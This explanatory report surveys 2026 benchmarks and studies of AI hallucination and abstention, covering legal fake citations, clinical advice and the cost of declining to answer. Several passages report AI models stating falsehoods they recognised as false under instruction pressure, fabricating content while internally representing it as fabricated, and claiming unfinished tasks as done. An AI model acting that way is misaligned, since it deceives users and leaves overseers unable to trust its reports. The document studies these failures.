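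AA-Omniscience covers more specialised knowledge. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, runs from −100 to 100. The team published 600 questions and kept the rest private.

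In October 2026 their company, Artificial Analysis (2026), released version 1.1. The company removed the public questions and those that had become too easy for models, added new ones, and revised any that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

The net score favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The company doesn't vary the penalty for wrong answers, so the score is a poor guide to how a model would behave for someone who needs to be 90% sure.

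HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, tests conversations with several turns, where a model can build on its own earlier mistakes. It starts from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and coding. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the source and checks whether it supports them. The test resembles professional use more than a quiz does, but counting unsupported claims doesn't measure how much useful information a cautious model left out.

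### Scores in autumn 2026

When AA-Omniscience launched, the leading model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A year later the best models were far above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders on 1 November 2026:

- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
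- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

This hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right. Any two of the three measures determine the third, so it is possible to work out how often each model was wrong. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is h × (1 − a), and the net score is a minus that share. For Gemini 4 Carbon,

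a = (0.54 + 0.11)/(1 + 0.11) ≈ 0.59.

The table compares it with Fable 5.1 and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was tested on the original version in spring 2026. Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5, the highest at the time, and arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 86% for the model's hallucination rate. The other figures are calculated from rounded ones, so they may be off by about a point, or slightly more in the last column.

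| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right − wrong | Right − 3 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | +20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | +46 | +2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | +54 | +45 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon answered about the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The change of test version can't explain the gap, since models scored only 2 points lower on average on version 1.1.

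Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon and is the better choice for anyone who would deduct less than about half a point for a wrong answer, while Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. Leaving out partly right answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gave were right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.5. A user with a 90% threshold would therefore gain from consulting Carbon on questions like these, but lose from consulting either of the other two.

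A model with a very low hallucination rate can also give fewer right answers. Argon's net score was no higher than 46, the third-best score, so with a hallucination rate of 4%, it got at most about 49% of the questions right.

In the press report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) gave a much lower rate for Carbon and attributed the figure to an update of the benchmark on 7 November. The company's own page from six days earlier gives 11%. The update may have changed the rate, Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, or 4.2% may be the share of all questions that Carbon got wrong, which comes to about 4.6% on the earlier figures. Voss also wrote that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions, but 22% matches Artificial Analysis's rate for that model among questions it failed to answer correctly. Until the company's page confirms the lower number, 11% is the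 figure to compare with other models' rates.

A model's score doesn't depend only on how much it knows. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev, a personal blog, listed hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to the blog, the differences are due to size, because models trained on more facts learn to always have an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro is about twice as large as GLM-5.2, but the two were also trained differently, and the developers of the other models have not published their sizes. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but were not always more reliable. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less.

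### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document published alongside a new model. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain several kinds of honesty test. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview gives results for factual questions in English and other languages, questions with false premises, pressure to contradict a belief, and input hallucinations, in which a model misreports what is in a file or an earlier message. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, describes three closed-book tests, including SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, that are scored by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. It reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

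Claude Fable 5 followed in June. It had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, more because it answered the most questions correctly than because it held back when unsure. *Behold Mythos!* notes that it ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, reports a net score of 0.57 per question for Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience's public questions. That is slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

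Because the net score hardly changed, the increases in right and wrong answers must have been about equal. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the extra answers were right about half the time. Someone who wants an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right would therefore prefer Mythos 5, while someone with a 50% threshold would have no preference. The card gives no score with a higher penalty for wrong answers, so readers have to work this out themselves.

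The score of 57 out of 100 is also well above the 46 that Fable 5.1 got on the private questions of version 1.1. There are several possible reasons:

- The new version has harder questions, although that lowered the average model's score by only 2 points.
- Fable 5.1 passes some questions to a less capable model when its safeguards intervene.
- The public questions may have become easier for models than the private ones. Artificial Analysis recalibrated its public set for version 1.1 so that the results would match, and across 86 models the two sets now differ by only 0.2 points on average.

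Whatever the cause, a developer's score on public questions shouldn't be compared directly with a score on the private ones.

Other results in the card show why one number can't measure honesty. In an automated audit with about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 misreported its inputs significantly less than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished a task when it had not. But it did worse on MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. For example, it was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked when the developer's instructions pushed it to. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false, so more training in admitting ignorance would not fix this problem.

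Anthropic also looked for cases where the model's activations didn't match its replies. A second network translated the activations into sentences, and an AI investigator compared those sentences with what the model had written. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and the researchers chose ones that monitoring had already flagged. In some of them, the model made something up while its activations apparently represented the content as fabricated. This fits the earlier evidence that models don't always act on the signals they have. Because the transcripts weren't a random sample, they don't show how often this happens.

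### Asking the same question again

Asking a model each question only once can't show whether it would give the same answer the next day. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact therefore asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), covers 22 of these questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff graded the replies by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

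Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers over time, and one stopped giving a coherent answer.

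Repeating the questions over several weeks can reveal changes that ten samples on one afternoon would miss, such as an update to the product. It also shows that an answer can be unreliable because a policy has changed, even if the model learned the old policy perfectly. The results illustrate kinds of failure, but 22 questions are too few to establish how common they are.

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures consistency on a larger scale but with easier material, such as school arithmetic, reading comprehension and simple logic puzzles. A model answers each question many times and gets credit only if every answer is right. In the results released on 24 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). When one right answer was enough for credit,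 the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

These two ways of scoring match the strict and lenient rules that Cheng's and Huang's teams used to draw the knowledge boundary. On easy questions, the choice of rule changes the best model's score by about 7 percentage points. These models score near-perfectly under the lenient rule, which shows that they can solve almost all the problems, so most of the remaining failures are on problems they can solve but don't solve every time.

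The strict score depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, but only a 37% chance of doing so a hundred times. Scores from exams with different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable. The score also doesn't show whether the model expressed doubt when it was wrong. A model that hedged only its wrong answers would be much safer to use than one that sounded certain, even if both scored 92.4%.

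### Do closed-book scores predict behaviour with search?

Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge, which tests without tools measure, still matters now that many chatbots can search the web, because a model needs it to choose useful search terms. In their example, a model is asked about "MCP" in software. A model with knowledge of the field will look up the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, while one without it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

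That is a reason to expect some connection, but the net score combines accuracy and hallucination rate, which search affects differently. Search can supply missing facts, so differences in stored knowledge matter less, but the model still has to admit when the results don't answer the question. The hallucination rate might therefore carry over better than accuracy, although a model could be cautious about its memory and still trust web pages too much.

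The results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that a model can improve in one of the two settings while getting worse in the other. It gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5 did, but misreported files and tool results less often than earlier models. In HalluHard, even the best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, often because a real source did not support the claim attached to it. Closed-book questions can't detect that kind of error because they give the model no source to misread.

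Some newer tests instead check finished work for false statements. In one, run by Artificial Analysis, models complete 120 private legal tasks with the source documents provided. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalises invention more severely than AA-Omniscience does, but the score reflects skill at legal work as well as the ability to admit a gap. To find out how far closed-book scores predict behaviour with search, researchers would need to give the same models the same questions with and without search, including some that no search can answer.

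### Does a poor score stop a release?

Anthropic bases its release decisions on the risk of catastrophic harm, testing each model against thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its card for the 5.1 models describes four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as AI and weapons. The thresholds don't include a maximum hallucination rate or a minimum score for abstention. The card covers factual tests in its alignment assessment, which contributes to the overall judgement of risk, but it doesn't specify any result on those tests that would have delayed the release.

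Calibration does come into one of these decisions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, citing weaknesses that included poor strategic judgement and "poor technical calibration". It treated the model's inability to judge its own ideas as evidence that the model was less dangerous, but still restricted access to some of its biological abilities.

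In November, the public argument about the next version also concerned catastrophic risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that version's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but objected to Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In the results he quotes, Mythos 5.2 still judged the novelty of its own ideas poorly and overrated minor variations on existing work.

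OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with a hallucination rate of 86%, although the company's own rules rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. A high hallucination rate therefore does not necessarily prevent a model's release. Developers may still use hallucination tests privately to choose between versions of a model, and their published documents would not necessarily mention it.

Rankings give developers another reason to care about this. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. It rewards declining to answer more than the leaderboards that Kalai's team examined in 2025 did. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, answering one more question raises the index score only if the answer is more than about 58% likely to be right.

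The formula works less well for a model that rarely abstains. If Fable 5.1 turned abstentions on 1% of all questions into right answers, its accuracy would rise by 1 point. Its hallucination rate would also rise, by about 2.2 points, because the rate is a share of the replies that aren't right, and there would be fewer of those but just as many wrong answers. After weighting, the change in accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index and the change in hallucination rate would subtract 0.11. The index would therefore fall slightly, even though the model had become more useful and made no new mistakes. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this.

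## When does admitting ignorance make deployment safer, and what does it cost?

Whether a model that seldom abstains puts people at risk depends on what they use it for. The safety argument for abstention has four premises:

1. Wrong answers do harm.
2. Users can't easily spot them.
3. The model can partly tell which of its answers are wrong.
4. When it abstains, someone or something better takes over.

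Abstention adds little safety where one of these fails, and it can make matters worse.

| Setting | Premise that fails | Likely effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| A pub quiz | 1: errors do little harm | Fewer right answers, no gain in safety |
| Code with thorough automatic tests | 2: the tests catch errors | Little gain, since bad code would fail anyway |
| A misconception the model shares | 3: the model is confidently wrong | The model still gives the wrong answer |
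| A patient who can't reach a clinician | 4: nobody takes over | The patient gets no advice |

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI, most of it fake citations. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

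The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The quarterly figures imply that about 944 cases date from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held when that year began, so the counts for recent quarters may grow too. The database can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

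A fake court case is one of the easiest errors to spot, because a search of court records won't find it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this search. People often don't check, in law or in science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

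The fourth premise is weaker in court. Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, and Hicks notes that such people often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Telling them to consult one is little help. A court database can replace the lawyer, at least for checking that a case exists. But legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17–33% in a study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

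### Clinical models that should have held back

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an assistant built on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinicians could ask it to comment on their notes and were free to ignore the reply. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115. In 67 of those, the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected the advice. Trained clinicians therefore missed or accepted the potential harm in more than half of these cases, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

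In 118 visits, however, the assistant reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes. An assistant that always abstained would have prevented the 67 bad changes but also the 118 good ones. The reviewers found hallucinations in only 50 visits, so at least 65 of the harmful recommendations contained none. Many involved an unsuitable medicine or a missed diagnosis, and a model trained only to admit missing facts might still have made those recommendations.

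Without a prompt urging caution, current models often answer when they should abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the right option from 495 medical exam questions and told five models to abstain if no option fitted. The models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt urging caution cut this to about 48%, but it also lowered accuracy on intact questions by an average of one percentage point for four of the models, and by more for Grok 3. The team also tested the models on 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice, and used language models to grade the responses.

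| Model | Picked an option when none was right: usual prompt | Cautious prompt | Gave unsafe or premature advice: usual prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% | 82% |

The exam figures are for MedQA, which supplied 250 of the altered questions. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on those questions and best on the provocative requests, so a hospital can't use a model's result on one test to predict its result on the other. In ordinary patient conversations missing important details, the models answered too soon in 5–36% of urgent cases but in 73–96% of cases that seemed low-risk. They reacted much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

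Two other tests support the same conclusion. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an "abstain" option affected models' uncertainty more than deleting key facts from the question did. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the question was hidden.

How well a system can tell when it is wrong also varies with the task. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, an eye-scan system (not a language model) withheld its recommendation on 89 of 412 examinations. Those 89 included 36 of its 61 errors, and it was right on 92.3% of the remaining examinations. The other 53 withheld recommendations were correct, so withholding is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct recommendation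 does good. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, an intensive-care system could release 86–97% of its predictions of death within a 10% error limit. For long hospital stays, its main model could release only about 15% of its predictions, even with a 20% limit.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) likewise found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty varies with medical specialty and question type. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between how often models abstained and how accurate they were. A hospital would therefore need to test the third premise on its own kind of questions.

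### A thousand clinical questions

Suppose a clinic expects 1,000 questions and can refer any of them to a clinician. A right answer from the model costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and a referral costs R. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average. That is less than R when p exceeds

t = 1 − R/E.

If an error costs £1,000 and a referral costs £100, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. Assuming the model's confidence is accurate, the next table compares answering each group of questions with referring it, at three different costs per referral.

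| Chance of being right | Questions | Cost of answering | Referral at £100 | Referral at £300 | No help available (£600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | £10,000 | £50,000 | £150,000 | £300,000 |
| 92% | 200 | £16,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 |
| 80% | 150 | £30,000 | £15,000 | £45,000 | £90,000 |
| 50% | 150 | £75,000 | £15,000 | £45,000 | £90,000 |

At £100 per referral, the model should answer the first two groups and refer the other 300 questions, which would cost £56,000. Answering everything would cost £131,000, and referring everything would cost £100,000.

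Suppose delays raise the cost of a referral to £300. The threshold drops to 70%, so the model should answer the 80% group as well, and the total cost rises to £101,000. If no clinician is available and a patient left without advice loses £600 on average, the threshold is 40%. The model should then answer every question, with a clear hedge on the last group. Keeping the 90% threshold in that clinic would cost £206,000, far more than answering every question.

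The cost of a referral includes the clinician's own mistakes. The £100 might be £40 for time plus £60 for a 6% chance of a £1,000 error. But the questions a model declines tend to be hard for people too. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) warns that clinicians may be less consistent on escalated messages because so many are ambiguous. If clinicians got 20% of the third group wrong, referring one of those questions would cost £240, compared with £200 for letting the model answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues more generally that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

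A deferral can also leave out what the patient most needs to know. In one case in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician judged a model's hedged reply to be an inappropriate deferral because the patient needed an urgent recommendation. A model can decline to name the illness and still tell the patient to seek care today.

### When search helps and when it misleads

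A model that lacks a fact can search for it, which is usually cheaper than a referral. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system adds the passages it finds to the prompt. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model could answer from its weights and whether any of three Wikipedia passages contained the answer. The table gives the share of questions in each group for Llama 2 7B across three sets of factual questions, and the model's results with the passages on a sample of 3,000.

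| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 16% of questions | 7% of questions; right on 86% of them |
| Model doesn't know it | 44% of questions; right on 50% of them | 34% of questions; never abstained |

Search did much more good than harm. It supplied answers to about half of the large group of questions the model couldn't answer alone. Useless passages may have misled the model on up to 14% of the small group it could answer alone, though it might have got some of those wrong anyway. The biggest problem was that the model gave answers to all of the third of questions that neither its own knowledge nor the search results could answer.

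Existing training methods did not improve this, because they teach models to answer despite irrelevant passages. Sun's team added a training stage with 10,000 preference pairs. When the model or the passages had the answer, the team ranked the right answer above other replies, including "I don't know". When neither did, the team ranked "I don't know" above any answer, even the right one, because the model would have been guessing. The percentages below, calculated from the published scores, count correct guesses in those cases as wrong.

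| Llama 2 7B with passages | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Trained to cope with irrelevant passages | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| The same, then Divide-Then-Align | 42% | 22% | 36% |

The last stage reduced right answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by 32, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.14 of the credit for a right one. About 14 of the 36 points of abstention were on questions the system could have answered. The stage also lowered the model's success rate from 62% to 53% on questions it didn't know but had useful passages for. These were small models with a simple search tool, but HalluHard showed that unsupported claims persist in much stronger models with web search.

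### Asking before acting

When only the user has the missing information, the model has to ask for it. With BODHI, a framework from King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one model asked a suitable clarifying question in 97% of cases, up from under 8%. A second model rose from zero to about 74%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). The researchers have tested BODHI only on written cases, and asking more often doesn't guarantee a better decision.

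In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) also tested models' decisions. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of each record. A model could diagnose, ask for one more item from the record or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 cases, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B did not all choose the same action. Qwen asked for more information in half the cases where it already had the full record.

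The researchers also gave Qwen the same cases with only two options, to diagnose or abstain.

| Qwen's options | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or hand over | 78 | 30 | 92 |

The extra options led to 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, and the reduction of two could be chance. Even if that reduction is real, the trade is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Qwen's choice of question didn't clearly help either. It was right in 65% of the diagnoses it made after getting the item it had asked for, compared with 67% after a random item. The test had no agreed label for when asking was the correct choice, so it measures the results of the models' choices rather than whether each choice was reasonable.

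An agent is a model that carries out a task through tools such as a browser or a file system. A user can question an unfounded assumption in a chatbot's reply, but an agent may act on one and build later steps on the result before anyone looks. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%.

The rule from the clinic applies to each action. Suppose the annoyance of a question counts as 1 unit of harm. If having to undo a mistaken file move counts as 5, the agent should move the file without asking when it is more than 80% sure. If an email to the wrong client counts as 200, it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. An agent with a single threshold would either ask too often about file moves or send too many emails without asking.

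Practical tasks may also weaken a model's caution. The models Okumura tested in June 2026 usually dropped their caution about causal claims when the user wanted business advice, even though each of the six scenarios had a flaw such as a missing control group. In 200 of the 240 practical trials, the user asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, and the model kept its caution in only one of those 200. Agents nearly always receive instructions of this kind.

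A short request to reconsider restored most of the caution, so Okumura suggests having one model make proposals and another audit the causal claims. This would add a check before any action, but the study didn't test such a system, and two similar models could miss the same errors.

### What abstention costs

The most direct drawback of admitting ignorance is that the model withholds some correct answers. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care. Developers can partly address this, as in the worked example, by setting the confidence threshold for answering according to how much harm wrong and withheld answers would do in the particular use, and lowering it where help is scarce. A better confidence signal also reduces the number of correct answers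 withheld, though no real signal eliminates the problem.

Users might also leave for a product that always answers. Suppose a developer cuts its wrong answers from 22% of questions to 5%, and the users who leave switch to a rival that is wrong on 37%. These figures roughly match the range among leading models on AA-Omniscience. Total errors would rise only if more than 53% of users left. Losing far fewer users could still hurt the developer's business, so it may refuse a change that would make the public safer.

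Confident errors can drive users away too. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which Kenyan health workers lost confidence in an AI tool after it gave unsuitable advice, such as recommending a drug they couldn't get. Voss reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own. If other courts follow, developers will pay for more of the harm caused by wrong answers, which may give them more reason to train models to admit ignorance.

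The expense of extra computation matters less in a clinic than in a free chatbot, because even sampling ten answers to every question costs little compared with a clinician's time.

A model may abstain more often for some people than for others. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* found that models were less likely to give anxious users a number for terms such as "likely". Language could have a similar effect. If a model knows less in Swahili than in English, a single confidence threshold might let it answer 80% of English questions but only 50% of Swahili ones. Lowering the threshold for Swahili would even out these rates, but it would also give Swahili speakers more wrong answers. It would be fairer to improve the Swahili answers, for instance by searching English sources and translating, and to check the model's confidence separately in each language.

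The drawback that is hardest to notice is false reassurance. When a system sometimes says "I don't know", people may assume its other answers are safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested an image classifier that answered only the 25% of digestive-tract images it was surest about. Accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, but the classifier still missed 39% of the abnormalities among those images. Its confidence was useful for identifying healthy tissue but much less useful for ruling out disease.

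In the clinic example, suppose the model is right on only 80% of the questions it rates at 92%. The 200 questions in that group would produce 40 errors instead of 16, and the total cost would rise from £56,000 to £80,000 with no extra warnings. To detect this, the clinic would also have to pay a clinician to review a random sample of the confident answers.
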